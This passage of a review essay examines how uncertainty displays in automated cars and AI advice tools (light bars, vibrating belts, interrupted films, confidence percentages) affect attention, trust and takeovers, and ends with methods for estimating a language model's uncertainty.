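| Exact lane | 3.92 s |
| Front or rear, but not the lane | 2.59 s |
| Nothing | 1.24 s |

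The figures come from encounters with a slower vehicle ahead in the driver's lane. Drivers performed better and rated their workload lower with the vague signal than with a belt that stayed silent until detection was certain. They performed best with an exact signal. When a vehicle approached from behind, they looked in the mirrors more.

Much of the safety gain must come from the earlier warning. The vehicles ahead were 40 km/h slower, so the silent belt, which started vibrating at 33 metres, gave three seconds' warning of a collision, while the vague signal gave nine. Drivers might have done just as well with a plain buzz at nine seconds that meant only "something ahead", and the researchers would have needed to test one to find out whether showing the uncertainty helped.

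The exact and vague signals are easier to compare, because both started at nine seconds. Drivers were about 1.3 seconds slower when they didn't know the lane. Yet they rated the two signals as about equally useful and satisfying, and their workload did not differ significantly. People may not notice how much a vague signal slows them down.

In rain that blurred the car's sensors but hardly affected the driver's view, drivers' workload was about the same with the vague signal as with the silent belt. They rated the signal's usefulness as neutral. The extra information did not seem to bother people who could see the traffic for themselves.

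*Feeling Uncertain* also raises a problem similar to that of the unlit strip. If a car turned the belt off whenever it judged that the driver had seen a hazard, she could not tell whether an inactive belt meant a clear road or a hazard the car judged she had already seen.

These drivers steered and watched the road throughout, and they met one hazard after another. In conditional automation, a driver might wear the belt for hours without feeling it vibrate. The experiment shows that people can quickly understand a vague direction signalled on their skin, but not whether they would do so after an hour of watching a film.

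### Uncertain predictions drawn on the road

Marks on the windscreen can be even more precise, showing uncertainty at the place in the scene where it applies. In *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Colley, Speidel and colleagues (2023) showed people videos of automated drives with coloured paths drawn on the road. A path in front of another vehicle marked that vehicle's predicted route. The path was blue close to the vehicle, where the prediction was fairly certain, and turned red further ahead.

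In the first study, 280 Americans each watched one of 13 versions of a two-minute simulated drive through a city. Twelve versions showed paths as single lines, double lines or widening cones, with or without colour and with or without fading, and one showed no paths. Mental workload averaged between 3.1 and 3.9 on a 20-point scale. Workload, trust and perceived safety did not differ significantly between versions. Colley and colleagues conclude that colour conveys uncertainty best, but no version was clearly better than the rest. They chose the coloured line for their next study partly because earlier research had favoured colour.

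The second study used almost seven minutes of footage from real roads and a neural network that predicted the paths of other vehicles. The 238 participants saw the automated car's own planned path, the predicted paths of others, both or neither. Again, workload did not differ significantly. People who saw the planned path trusted the car more than those who did not (3.71 compared with 3.41 on a five-point scale). The abstract also reports higher perceived safety, but the difference was not significant in the results.

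Every path in the second study had uncertainty colours, so this rise in trust may have come simply from seeing the car's planned path and is not evidence that showing uncertainty helps. One participant said the colours had raised doubts about whether the car could cope, which suggests that they may even have made the rise smaller.

The marks also made the car seem to drive better. People who saw the predicted paths of other vehicles rated its braking and acceleration at 5.67 out of 7, compared with 5.24 for people who did not, although both groups watched the same drive. A person was driving the car because the researchers needed the computing power to record data, and they calculated the paths afterwards. A polished display can evidently raise people's opinion of a car's skill without any change in its driving, which is a risk if the aim is to prevent overreliance.

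Drawing predictions on the road also forces designers to leave some out. The network produced six possible paths for each vehicle, but Colley and colleagues drew only the most probable one to avoid clutter. If a van had a 55 per cent chance of going straight on and a 45 per cent chance of turning across the car's path, the viewer would see only the line going straight on. The line's colour could show uncertainty about how far along it the van would be, but nothing would show that the van might turn.

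The results on mental load are encouraging but limited. Participants sat at a computer and were told to follow the whole journey attentively. They had no side task and never had to take over. A driver absorbed in a book would still need a light or a vibration to make her look up. The video studies did not test whether she could then make sense of the coloured paths along with the traffic, possibly with only seconds to act.

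## Whether people keep heeding the display

A light strip or a vibrating seat makes a driver less likely to miss a rise in the system's uncertainty, but she still has to decide each time whether to look up. If she has looked up thirty times and never found anything wrong, she has less reason to do it the next time.

Researchers often cannot tell whether a person missed a signal or ignored it, even with eye tracking. If a driver is watching a film and keeps her eyes on the screen when a light comes on beside it, she may not have seen the light, or she may have seen it and chosen to keep watching. A brighter light would help if she had missed the signal, but would only annoy her if she had ignored it.

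### Who decides when to stop

A car can also take the decision away from the driver by stopping the film. *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People* (McFarlane, 2002) sorts interruptions by who controls their timing. In its example, an operator steers a drone while eight software agents search for anything that could affect the drone's mission. The last column of the table adds a possible equivalent in a car.

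| Method | In the drone example | In a car |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiated | An agent announces that it has news, and the operator decides when to deal with it, or whether to | A light changes colour beside the film |
| Immediate | An alert makes her stop steering and respond at once | The film stops |
| Mediated | A go-between, such as a digital assistant, decides when and how an agent may interrupt | The car waits for the end of a scene, then stops the film |
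| Scheduled | Agents may interrupt only at set times, such as every 15 minutes | The film pauses every 15 minutes |

McFarlane compared four methods of interrupting people in an experiment with 36 participants, who had to break off from a game to do a matching task. Negotiated interruptions, which let people choose when to respond, worked best overall, but immediate ones were best where small differences in timing were critical. A few seconds rarely matter to a driver when the display shows only that the car's confidence level is lower than usual, so she can reasonably choose when to respond. That delay matters a great deal after a takeover request.

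Each method has a drawback. Negotiating takes effort, and McFarlane cites earlier research in which people sometimes preferred an immediate interruption for that reason. A go-between needs supervision. Immediate interruptions can make people lose their place in an important task. McFarlane describes a Northwest Airlines crew in Detroit who broke off their preflight checklist to talk to air traffic control, never went back to it, and crashed after taking off with the flaps wrongly set.

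### Bars beside a film, and a film that stops

Gerber, Schroeter and colleagues (2024), in *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs*, compared a display that drivers could ignore with an interruption they could not. They recruited 215 drivers aged 20 to 76, far more than in the other simulator studies of uncertainty displays.

The participants sat in a stationary car surrounded by screens showing a real 14-minute drive through a city, along a highway and into the suburbs. Thirteen one-minute documentaries played on a simulated head-up display, which places a picture in the driver's view of the road. To give people a reason to look past the films, Gerber and colleagues added round green signs to the roadside and asked participants to press a button when they saw one. Participants knew they would have to answer questions about the films, but their instructions gave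 the signs priority.

The car's uncertainty came from 18 specialists who watched the drive beforehand and turned a mouse wheel between 0 (stable) and 9 (unstable). Some judged the traffic, and others judged how hard the scene would be for a car's sensors, for its decision-making or for a human driver. Their average rating describes how difficult the drive looked, not how often a car would have failed.

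One group saw only the films. A second group also saw wing-shaped bars beside the picture, which grew and turned from green through yellow to red as uncertainty rose. A third group saw the words "check environment" replace the picture whenever uncertainty passed a fixed threshold, while the sound continued. The last group had both the bars and the interruptions. Gerber and colleagues call this combination mediated because the bars show that an interruption is coming, though a mediator in McFarlane's sense would also choose a convenient moment to interrupt.

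The table gives the average number of seconds people spent looking at the area where the films played. The last column is the difference between the other two. Six people's recordings failed, which left 209.

| Group | Whole drive | Low or medium uncertainty | High uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films only | 473.3 | 429.6 | 43.7 |
| Bars | 511.8 | 465.4 | 46.4 |
| Interruptions | 376.5 | 351.7 | 24.8 |
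| Bars and interruptions | 354.5 | 331.7 | 22.8 |

Interruptions reduced the time people spent looking at the films by 97 seconds, or about a fifth. Some of this was inevitable because the picture was missing for part of the drive, but about 78 of the 97 seconds came from periods when the film was playing for everybody. After a few interruptions, people looked at the film less even while it was playing.

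The evidence that the effect persisted is borderline for the group with interruptions alone (p = 0.049), and the true reduction while the film was playing could be anything from almost nothing to two and a half minutes. The reduction was somewhat larger and clearer in the group with both bars and interruptions (p = 0.007), which makes the effect more credible. On the highway, where interruptions were rarer, Gerber and colleagues also saw people in both groups glance at the road repeatedly and at about the same moments, which they call "echoes" of the interruptions.

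It is less clear why the interruptions worked. The message told people what to do, while the bars only gave them information, so the instruction may have mattered more than the missing picture. The timing of the interruptions may not have mattered. Gerber and colleagues did not test a group whose film stopped at random moments, and such a group might have checked the road just as often. In that case, the result would be evidence that interruptions work, but only weak evidence about the effect of displaying uncertainty.

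Viewing time also varied widely between people. In the group with interruptions alone, one person looked at the film area for less than two seconds in the whole drive and another for 701 seconds. They may have spent some of that time looking at the road, because the picture was partly transparent and the eye tracker could not distinguish watching the film from looking through it.

### Whether the bars did harm

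People with the bars looked at the films for 39 seconds longer in total than people without them, but a gap at least that large would be common even if the bars had no effect (p = 0.64). The results are compatible with anything from 48 seconds less to 126 seconds more. These totals therefore do not establish Gerber and colleagues' claim that the bars had negative effects when the film was never interrupted.

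That range does rule out a large benefit, since a study of this size would probably have shown a cut in film-watching of more than about a tenth. The last column of the table is more informative because it covers the periods when the bars were red and people had most reason to look away from the films. In those periods, they looked at the films for 46 seconds with the bars and 44 without them.

The suggestion of harm rests mainly on maps of where each group was looking. Gerber watched a video of these maps repeatedly in slow motion, noted differences between the groups and discussed them with colleagues. People with the bars seemed to watch the film for longer and to look up late when a pedestrian threatened to step into the road near the end. This could matter a great deal, but the maps also showed which display each group had, so Gerber knew which group he was judging. Measuring how long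 each participant took to look at the pedestrian would be a better test.

The claim that bars and interruptions together work better than interruptions alone has the same weakness. The two groups differed by 22 seconds over the whole drive, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.90). On the maps, people with both seemed to look up sooner and more often. A warning may plausibly help people prepare to stop watching, and McFarlane cites earlier experiments in which short warnings before an interruption helped. But the gaze totals neither confirm nor rule out a small advantage.

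The groups also did not differ significantly in how many roadside signs they noticed, so people whose films stopped spent more time looking elsewhere without noticing measurably more. The paper prints the same test result for the number of signs noticed and for the speed of response, so one is probably a misprint. Gerber and colleagues added the signs to compete for attention, not to measure situation awareness, and the signs may have been too easy or too few to reveal a difference.

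People whose films were interrupted remembered them about as well as the others did. The median number of wrong answers out of 13 was one in the group with films only and two in each of the other groups, and the difference was not significant. However, the sound never stopped, so people could still follow the story during interruptions. All four groups gave the automated system a median usability score of about 56 out of 100. Gerber and colleagues conclude that designers should not be afraid to interrupt, but people might object more if the car interrupted a work call or a film they had chosen themselves.

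### Why other displays had more effect

Gerber and colleagues' result seems to conflict with the experiments in which a heartbeat or light-strip display led to safer takeovers, but the tasks were very different. A driver who leaves a search puzzle loses only a few points, whereas one who looks away from a film misses part of it. Gerber and colleagues' participants also expected a quiz about the films, which gave them a reason to keep watching when the bars turned red.

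The drivers had little to fear from doing so, because the car never failed during the drive and nobody had to take over. They had seen a takeover request beforehand, but only while the car was stopped at a traffic light. Drivers in the fog experiment, by contrast, had practised emergency manoeuvres first. If the bars turn red several times and nothing happens, a sensible person takes them less seriously, as people do after false alarms.

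The roadside signs may also have hidden a benefit of the bars, because a display adds less when people are already checking the road for another reason. People without bars spent about 56 per cent of the drive looking at the films, which left up to 44 per cent for the road and everything else. In the fog experiment, drivers without a display had hardly looked at the road.

The bars may have been easier to miss than the heartbeat, which had a red flash, or the light strip, which was paired with a vibrating seat. They changed colour and size beside a moving picture, and the uncertainty they showed rose and fell quickly. The researchers think people felt burdened by having to decide whether to stop watching. That would explain why people ignored bars they had seen, but the experiment does not show that they had seen them.

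Even if Gerber and colleagues' drivers did watch the films longer with the bars, they were not necessarily less safe. Helldin and colleagues' drivers took over faster with bars despite watching the road less. Gerber and colleagues could not test whether this was also true of their drivers, because their study did not include a takeover.

### What happens over a week

All of these drivers saw their display in a single visit or on two short trips. In *A Longitudinal Simulator Study to Explore Drivers’ Behaviour*, Large, Burnett and colleagues (2019) had 49 people make the same simulated half-hour commute on five consecutive days. The car drove itself for about 20 minutes of each trip, and participants could bring whatever they liked to pass the time. More than 80 per cent used a phone, and up to a quarter read something on paper.

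Participants looked at the road for about a third of the automated drive on Monday, but for less than a fifth by Friday. Their trust in the car was already high on Monday, at 5.4 on a seven-point scale, and rose over the week.

On Thursday, bad weather forced an emergency takeover with ten seconds' notice instead of the usual minute. Drivers' trust did not fall that day or the next, and they still looked at the road less on Friday than earlier in the week. An emergency that ends well may even reassure people, because it shows them that the car alerts them when they need to take over and that they can cope.

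Over the week, drivers became less attentive before takeovers, but the takeovers improved with practice. On Monday, drivers drifted more than two metres from the centre of their lane after taking control and had not returned to it ten seconds later. By Thursday and Friday, they stayed within the lane.

About half of the participants had a display that showed the car's sensors in green, amber or red, with a soft tone at each change. In the emergency, they looked at the road and put a hand on the wheel 2.1 seconds sooner than the others. This is the best evidence that a display can still help after several days of use. The size of the benefit is harder to interpret, because the sensors on the display turned red as part of the emergency. If they did so even slightly before the takeover alarm, some of the 2.1 seconds came from the earlier warning.

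The sensor display did not make people check their mirrors more, but a message to check for hazards, tested in a separate part of the experiment, did. Half of the drivers saw this message before the instruction to take control, and 36 per cent of them checked both side mirrors. Among drivers who were told only to take control, about 4 per cent checked the left mirror and nobody checked the right. As with the interrupted films, people responded to an instruction that named the action. But most of the drivers who saw the message still did not check both mirrors, and as a group they did not clearly drive better afterwards.

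Large and colleagues report the decline in road-watching for all drivers together, so we cannot tell whether the sensor display slowed or sped up that decline. On ordinary days, the display changed rarely, for about 30 seconds at a time, while nothing changed on the road. Those changes could show whether people respond to a display or to the weather, but the researchers did not report where drivers looked during them.

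Phones also limit how well a car can interrupt what the driver is doing. The car can stop a film on its own screen, but it would need a connection to the driver's phone to stop one there, and it cannot interrupt a paper book.

### Drivers who missed the change

In an earlier five-day study from the same laboratory, *Design Implications of Drivers' Engagement with Secondary Activities During Highly-Automated Driving*, Large, Burnett and colleagues (2017) gave six drivers a "health bar" on a tablet in the centre console. Like a phone's battery symbol, it lost segments and changed from green to amber to red as the car's condition worsened. On the fourth day, in heavy fog, the bar fell quickly into the red, and drivers then had five seconds to take over.

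Two of the six drivers, one reading an article and the other watching a film, did not notice the bar falling and learned of the problem only from the takeover alarm. Another driver saw the segments disappear and put both hands on the wheel in case something happened. A driver watching a film on a laptop noticed the fog and the falling bar, moved the laptop to the passenger seat and went on watching with the wheel clear.

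Moving the laptop is the kind of partial response that graded levels should make possible. The driver missed very little of the film and could then steer without moving anything first.

Six drivers are too few to estimate how often people miss a change, as Large and colleagues stress, but the drivers' comments help explain the misses. One often checked the bar while reading email or Facebook, but said that when watching videos, "I hardly noticed the health bar". Email has more natural pauses in which to look up than a video does. The drivers who trusted the car most glanced at the bar least, so the people who most need a warning may be the least likely to see it.

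The bar's behaviour earlier in the week may have made matters worse. For three days it had moved at random between green and amber, with no consequences, so drivers had good reason to ignore the changes. The 2019 display changed less often and sounded a tone when it did, which may be why it still helped on the fourth day, but the two studies differed in too many other ways to be sure.

After the emergency, two of the six drivers trusted the car less and three trusted it more; the sixth missed the last day. Those whose trust fell took the emergency as a sign that the car was not good enough, while the others were impressed that it had detected its own limits. The same event can evidently raise or lower trust, depending on how people interpret it.

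### Fewer routine checks

People also look at parts of a display less once they know it. Ulahannan, Jennings and colleagues (2020), in *Designing an Adaptive Interface*, tracked the eyes of 17 people over five days in a simulated car that they had to supervise. Nine icons on a tablet showed information such as the route, the battery and the hazards the car had detected. People spent 2.87 per cent of their time looking at the tablet on the first day and 1.75 per cent on the last, but this difference was not significant.

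The changes for individual icons were clearer. People looked at the hazard icon 16.4 times on the second day and 2.9 times on the fifth. As the week went on, they looked more often at the icon showing whether the automation was on. After seeing the car detect hazards correctly for several days, they may have felt little need to keep checking and wanted to know only that it was still driving. This would be reasonable if the car never failed, but a hazard icon is most useful when the car misses a hazard.

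A three-day study of 27 people, *Using Glance Behaviour to Inform the Design of Adaptive HMI* (Ulahannan, Thompson and colleagues, 2021), found a different pattern for the same icon. Looks at the hazard icon did not fall significantly, while looks at four others, including road signs and the battery, dropped after the first day and then levelled off. Part of the early checking was probably curiosity about a new screen.

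These drivers still responded when something important appeared. During ordinary driving, they looked 2.4 times a minute at the line of text explaining the car's actions. The rate roughly doubled after a low-temperature warning that required no action, and it rose to 22 when the text warned them that they would have to take over in two minutes. Reading a sentence takes several fixations, so the count exaggerates how often people returned to the text, but they had clearly noticed it.

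People can therefore stop checking a display routinely and still react when it signals a change. But the drivers in this study had no film to watch, and the warnings were rare and new, so the study cannot show how people would respond after many warnings.

### Trust after repeated rides

Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction*, followed 50 Americans who watched six eight-minute videos of city driving over three days, one each morning and evening. Coloured overlays showed which vehicles, people and signs the car had detected, and icons above pedestrians showed its prediction of whether they would cross. The overlays did not state a level of uncertainty, so viewers could see it only indirectly, when the software missed someone or an icon flickered between two predictions.

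Among people using the overlays, trust rose from 3.43 on the first day to 3.92 on the third, on a five-point scale. Perceived safety rose from 0.94 to 1.60 on a scale from −3 to 3. Mental workload and people's ratings of their own situation awareness did not change significantly.

Jansen and colleagues attribute the rise in trust to repeated exposure to the overlays. However, every participant saw them, so the rides alone may have raised it. Trust also rose among Large and colleagues' drivers, half of whom had no sensor display. The car in the videos always drove smoothly, and people may have learned more from six uneventful rides than from the mistakes on the screen.

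Of the 25 people who left comments, ten complained about wrong or unstable overlays, including one that marked a statue as a person. Nine found the colours and flickering distracting, and one reported headaches. Average trust still rose. Some of that rise may have been overtrust if the car deserved no more trust on the third day than on the first, but the study did not measure how much trust was justified.

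Jansen and colleagues also did not measure whether people heeded the display. They did not track people's eyes, and their imagined car did not need a driver to take over. A later three-day study, *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026), likewise relied on people's own ratings. It recommends adding measures of safety, situation awareness and takeovers, and following people for weeks or months.

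None of these studies gave any participant more than about two and a half hours of automated driving. A commuter whose car drove itself for 20 minutes each way would exceed that on the fourth day.

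## What happens when the displayed level is wrong

In the main driving experiments, the displays followed a script based on the fog or, in Gerber and colleagues' study, on specialists' ratings. These experiments therefore can't show what happens when a real car wrongly estimates its chance of failing.

The display in a real car can be wrong in two ways. It can show high uncertainty while the system is working well, which gives the driver a false alarm, or low uncertainty when the system is about to fail, which gives her false reassurance. Alarm researchers call the second error a miss.

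### Why false reassurance is hard to notice

One event seldom proves a reading wrong. If the car shows a 20 per cent chance of failure and then drives on safely, the reading may have been right, because four in five such readings should end that way. It takes a long record to tell whether the car fails on 20 of 100 such stretches or on 2, and the driver does not keep one. She remembers putting down her book for four apparent false alarms, and she may start to ignore the display even though it is accurate.

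A driver who looks up from her reading because the display wrongly shows high uncertainty finds out that nothing happened. When the display shows low uncertainty, she keeps reading, and if the car misjudges a bend but gets round it by luck, she never learns that the displayed level was too low. She therefore notices most false alarms but hardly any false reassurance until one case ends badly.

Drivers also see low uncertainty readings for most of the drive. Suppose a car shows low uncertainty on 950 of 1,000 stretches of road and high uncertainty on the other 50. If it fails on 1 in 100 of the low-uncertainty stretches and 1 in 10 of the high-uncertainty ones, there will be about ten failures at the low level and five at the high one. About two-thirds of the failures then happen when the display has given the driver no reason to look up, even though it separates safe stretches from risky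 ones quite well.

Researchers distinguish compliance (responding to a warning) from reliance (carrying on when there is none). False alarms give people a reason to comply less, and misses give them a reason to rely less. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*, cite older alarm research in which false alarms did more damage than misses, partly because people notice and remember them better. But in their own simulator study of 30 people, trust was higher in scenes where the car could raise a false alarm than in scenes where it could miss a pedestrian. Those scenes included some in which the car was correct, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the errors.

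### What repeated false alarms do

*Compliance with Monitoring Requests, Biomechanical Readiness, and Take-Over Performance* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the classic experiments on crying wolf, in which the psychologist Breznitz warned people that they would get an electric shock in three minutes. They could weaken the shock by pressing a pedal, which cost them money. The experimenter then called off the shock. After such false alarms, people were less likely to press the pedal, pressed it fewer times and started later.

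Drivers seem to give up some precautions sooner than others. *Beyond mere take-over requests* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) tested a simulated car that said "Please monitor" 12 seconds before each zebra crossing, while the driver played a game on a tablet. If pedestrians stepped out, a takeover request followed seven seconds later. Three of the five crossings were empty, so most monitoring requests were not followed by a takeover request. They still helped. When a takeover request did come, drivers braked 0.44 seconds sooner than they did without the earlier monitoring request, and their minimum time-to-collision was 2.83 seconds instead of 2.56.

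Zhang and colleagues then studied the videos from this experiment. Every driver looked up at every request, including those who had just passed an empty crossing, but whether they had a hand or foot ready seemed to depend on what earlier requests had led to. Among drivers whose first two requests had not led to a takeover, three of six had a hand ready at the third request and none of four had a foot ready. Among those whose first two requests had both led to a takeover, all three had a hand ready and all four had a foot ready. The group sizes differ because some recordings were unusable. These groups are tiny, but the pattern is plausible, since drivers can glance up without interrupting their game much but have to stop playing to put the tablet away.

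The drivers could also see the crossing and understand why the car had asked them to watch. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which drivers braked more often for collision alarms with a visible reason than for alarms with none. *An Exploratory Study of Driver Response to Reduced System Confidence Notifications* (Tijerina, Blommer and colleagues, 2016) provides similar evidence from 34 people in a simulated 32-minute drive, with 16 stretches where the car might drift out of its lane. Some drivers responded later when few notices came before a real failure and the drivers could not see why the car was drifting. Fewer responses were late when every notice matched a real need to take over.

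A single false alarm may even make people more careful. In an experiment for its 2024 road safety report, the vehicle-testing company DEKRA found that drivers watched the traffic about ten per cent more after an unfounded takeover request than on a faultless drive. A justified request had much the same effect. Perhaps both kinds of request reminded drivers that the car had limits.

The evidence from weather warnings is also mixed. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (Fadurudeen, 2026) cites surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States, which found that fears of a cry-wolf effect may be exaggerated. It also cites a study that found that a county's rate of false warnings predicted how people responded, although it did not predict how many false alarms they thought they had received.

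People probably tolerate a few false alarms, particularly if they can see the reason and only have to glance up. But the driving experiments involved at most a few dozen notices, and a commuter could receive thousands.

### When the warning does not come

In the last drive of Lu and colleagues' experiment, the car prompted drivers to monitor the road and pedestrians stepped out, as in earlier drives, but the car issued no takeover request. Three of 38 drivers hit the pedestrians, even though they were watching the road and had their hands on the wheel. In interviews, all three said they had expected a takeover request and relied on it.

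The others took 2.37 seconds to start braking, compared with 1.82 seconds at their second takeover request. Their minimum time-to-collision fell from 2.91 seconds to 1.98. Some of that drop may have come from the car, which slowed slightly whenever it issued a takeover request.

This car in effect had three levels: carry on, watch and take over. Drivers at the middle level took the absence of a request to take over as a sign that they need not act, even though the researchers had told them that the request would come only if the car detected the danger. This was a reasonable inference, because every earlier group of pedestrians had come with a request. Raising the level from low to medium therefore gives incomplete protection when the danger calls for the highest level.

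*Impact of Road Event Recognition Reliability in Autonomous Vehicles* (Chen and Liu, 2025) found that misses did more harm than false alarms. Its 60 participants went on six simulated drives with 15 events each, and the car handled 93, 80 or 60 per cent of those events correctly. Drivers responded to the next takeover request 0.41 seconds more slowly after the car had missed an obstacle. They responded 0.14 seconds faster after a false alarm, but chance could easily explain that difference. Drivers also trusted the car less when its errors were misses.

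Chen and Liu report that drivers stayed sceptical of the car's alerts after several errors, so drivers may have responded more slowly to the next alert because they paused to check whether it was real. If so, a miss harms compliance as well as reliance.

When the car failed to warn them, drivers took control 0.65 seconds later than when it did. The gap was 1.57 seconds for drivers who had a side task and the most reliable car (6.09 seconds against 4.52). That car was 93 per cent reliable and made one error per drive, so the 1.57-second gap is based on few events, but it fits the automation conundrum, the idea that people are least prepared for the rarest failures.

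### A wrong percentage beside AI advice

Researchers can change the confidence an AI displays without changing its advice. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, had 126 people decide whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants first answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer with its confidence as a percentage, and could change their own answer. The displayed confidence differed between the three groups, but the AI was right 70 per cent of the time in each.

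| Average confidence shown | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | 70% | 7.2 points |

When the displayed confidence was ten points too high or too low, people lost about two-fifths of the benefit. Only 29 per cent of those with the underconfident AI and 26 per cent of those with the overconfident one recognised that the confidence was wrong.

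The ten-point difference may have mattered so much because of how accurate people were on their own. Without AI, they were right about 65 per cent of the time on these photographs. The overconfident AI's confidence scores ran from 65 to 95, so someone who believed them would have had little reason to prefer her own answer, unless she felt unusually sure of a photograph. A calibrated AI's scores ran from 55 to 85, and the lower ones gave her a reason to keep her own answer. An error does most harm when it moves readings across the point at which the user should act differently, as with a warning threshold in a car.

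Telling people that their AI was miscalibrated did not solve the problem. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told participants whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback on ten practice photographs. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the fault. They could in principle have corrected for it by adding or subtracting ten points, but they trusted the AI's answers less, although these were as good as before. They gained only 7.0 points with the underconfident AI and 8.0 with the overconfident one, compared with 12.5 for people with a calibrated AI.

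Only the confidence score deserved less trust, but people also lowered their trust in the answers. This is a failure of what Lee and See call specificity.

A few wrong readings in a row can also have a lasting effect. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), participants saw a simulated AI answer 60 invented questions. They used its displayed confidence to judge whether each answer was right, and bet up to 10 cents on their judgement. For most of the game the pattern was easy to learn, because every answer with a confidence above 55 per cent was right and every answer below 45 per cent was wrong.

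One group then saw five wrong answers in a row with confidence between 70 and 100 per cent. Afterwards they bet 5 cents on average and judged 78 per cent of answers correctly, compared with 7 cents and 89 per cent in a group that never saw such errors. Another group saw five right answers with very low confidence. Their bets fell less, but they earned 4.2 cents a question, almost as little as the 4.0 cents earned after the confident errors. The group that saw no errors earned 5.2 cents.

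When Dhuliawala and colleagues varied the number of confident errors, a single error had no clear effect on bets. People who had seen five still bet less in the last 20 questions than those who had seen none (5.3 cents compared with 6.8), although by then they judged the answers almost as well. Their caution was reasonable, because nobody had told them that the errors were over, and a confidence score that had failed five times in a row might well fail again.

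### Two meanings of "calibrated"

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, report a much larger difference between good and bad confidence signals. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five answer options each. Participants first answered alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The advice was right for half of the puzzles, which was still better than most people could do alone, since participants in a pilot study had solved only about 26 per cent.

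Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after people saw the advice on the eight puzzles with what the paper calls calibrated confidence. It rose by 2 points on the seven with miscalibrated confidence, which is compatible with no gain. The other five puzzles had medium confidence.

"Calibrated" here meant that, on each puzzle, the AI showed high confidence when it was right and low confidence when it was wrong. This is stricter than signal calibration, which compares confidence with accuracy across many answers. Suppose an AI gives ten answers, each at 80 per cent confidence, and eight are right. Its signal calibration is perfect, but if 80 per cent counts as high confidence, the two wrong answers are miscalibrated under Fregosi and colleagues' definition. To avoid this, the AI would have to identify which two answers were wrong.

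Two separate qualities are involved, and a display can have either without the other. Here are three displays for the same ten answers:

| Confidence for the 8 right answers | Confidence for the 2 wrong answers | Signal calibration error | Chance that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 0 points | 50% (a coin toss) |
| 100% | 0% | 0 points | 100% |
| 60% | 50% | 42 points | 100% |

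The third column shows the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the displayed confidence and the share of answers that were right at that confidence, weighted by the number of answers. In the third row, the gap is 40 points for eight answers and 50 points for two. The last column measures discrimination, with ties counted as half.

The first display gives an accurate overall figure but doesn't help users choose which answers to check. The third gives badly wrong percentages, yet a user who learned to check everything below 55% would catch both errors. Li and colleagues changed the average confidence, while Fregosi and colleagues compared puzzles where the label pointed towards the right decision with puzzles where it pointed away from it.

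A good part of their gap therefore follows from the fact that people take confident advice more often. Imagine someone who pays no attention to the puzzles when she reads the advice. She starts with 26 per cent right, adopts high-confidence advice 60 per cent of the time and low-confidence advice 25 per cent of the time. If half of the advice in each group is right, her gain is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.74 \times 0.60 - 0.26 \times 0.25) \approx 19 \text{ points}$$

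on the calibrated puzzles and

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.74 \times 0.25 - 0.26 \times 0.60) \approx 1 \text{ point}$$

on the miscalibrated ones. The adoption rates are invented, but they nearly reproduce the published result with no sensitivity to calibration at all.

The experiment shows that people act on a verbal label even when the AI is right only half the time. The order of the puzzles may have encouraged this, because the first three came with no wrong or miscalibrated advice.

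Participants also rated the usefulness of the advice on a four-point scale. Calibrated advice scored 2.21 and miscalibrated advice 2.09. The gap between high-confidence advice (2.48) and low-confidence advice (1.87) was five times as large. A company that tuned its product by such ratings would have a stronger incentive to raise the displayed confidence than to make it accurate.

### Estimating a language model's uncertainty

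To show uncertainty, an AI assistant needs a number or level to display. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Designers have three common ways to estimate how likely that answer is to be wrong.

**Word probabilities.** Before each token, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer:

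$$P(\text{answer}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

Using token probabilities requires only one answer, but they measure how likely the wording is, which is not quite the same as how likely the claim is to be true. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model might start its answer with "Canberra" 60 per cent of the time, "Sydney" 10 per cent, and "The", as in "The capital is Canberra", the remaining 30 per cent. The 60 per cent then understates how certain the model is of the answer. Long answers also get low probabilities because the probabilities of their tokens are multiplied. Twenty tokens at 95 per cent each have a combined probability of only 36 per cent, so designers often use the average per token or the probability of the least likely word.

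The designer can ask the model to report its own confidence as a percentage or a phrase such as "fairly sure". This works with any model, and readers can understand the result at once. But the percentage is generated text like the rest of the answer, and the method doesn't ensure that it matches how often such answers are right.

A designer can estimate a model's uncertainty by asking it the same question ten times, with some randomness in the choice of words, and counting how many answers mean the same thing. Seven matching answers suggest more uncertainty than ten. Because the count is based on meaning, differences in wording don't register as disagreement. The method takes about ten times as much computation as asking once, and a model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it all ten times. The count is also imprecise, since a model that would give a particular answer 70 per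 cent of the time in the long run will give it anywhere from five to nine times in most sets of ten. If a display had many fine levels, the differences between them would mostly reflect this random variation.

A designer can test any of these estimates on questions with known answers, using the two measures in the table above. Relabelling can often correct poor signal calibration. If answers scored at 90 per cent are right 70 per cent of the time, the display can show 70 per cent instead, as long as users ask questions similar to those in the test. Poor discrimination cannot be corrected this way, because right and wrong answers with the same score still get the same label.

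All three estimates also depend on the information the model is given. If a crucial fact is missing, the input may contain no sign that anything is wrong. Fadurudeen measured this in October 2026 with a weather assistant built on Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6. The test replayed 69 cases in which an official American weather alert was in force and 32 without one.

| What the assistant had | Falsely reassuring answers during an alert | Severity above "none" when there was no alert |
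|---|---|---|
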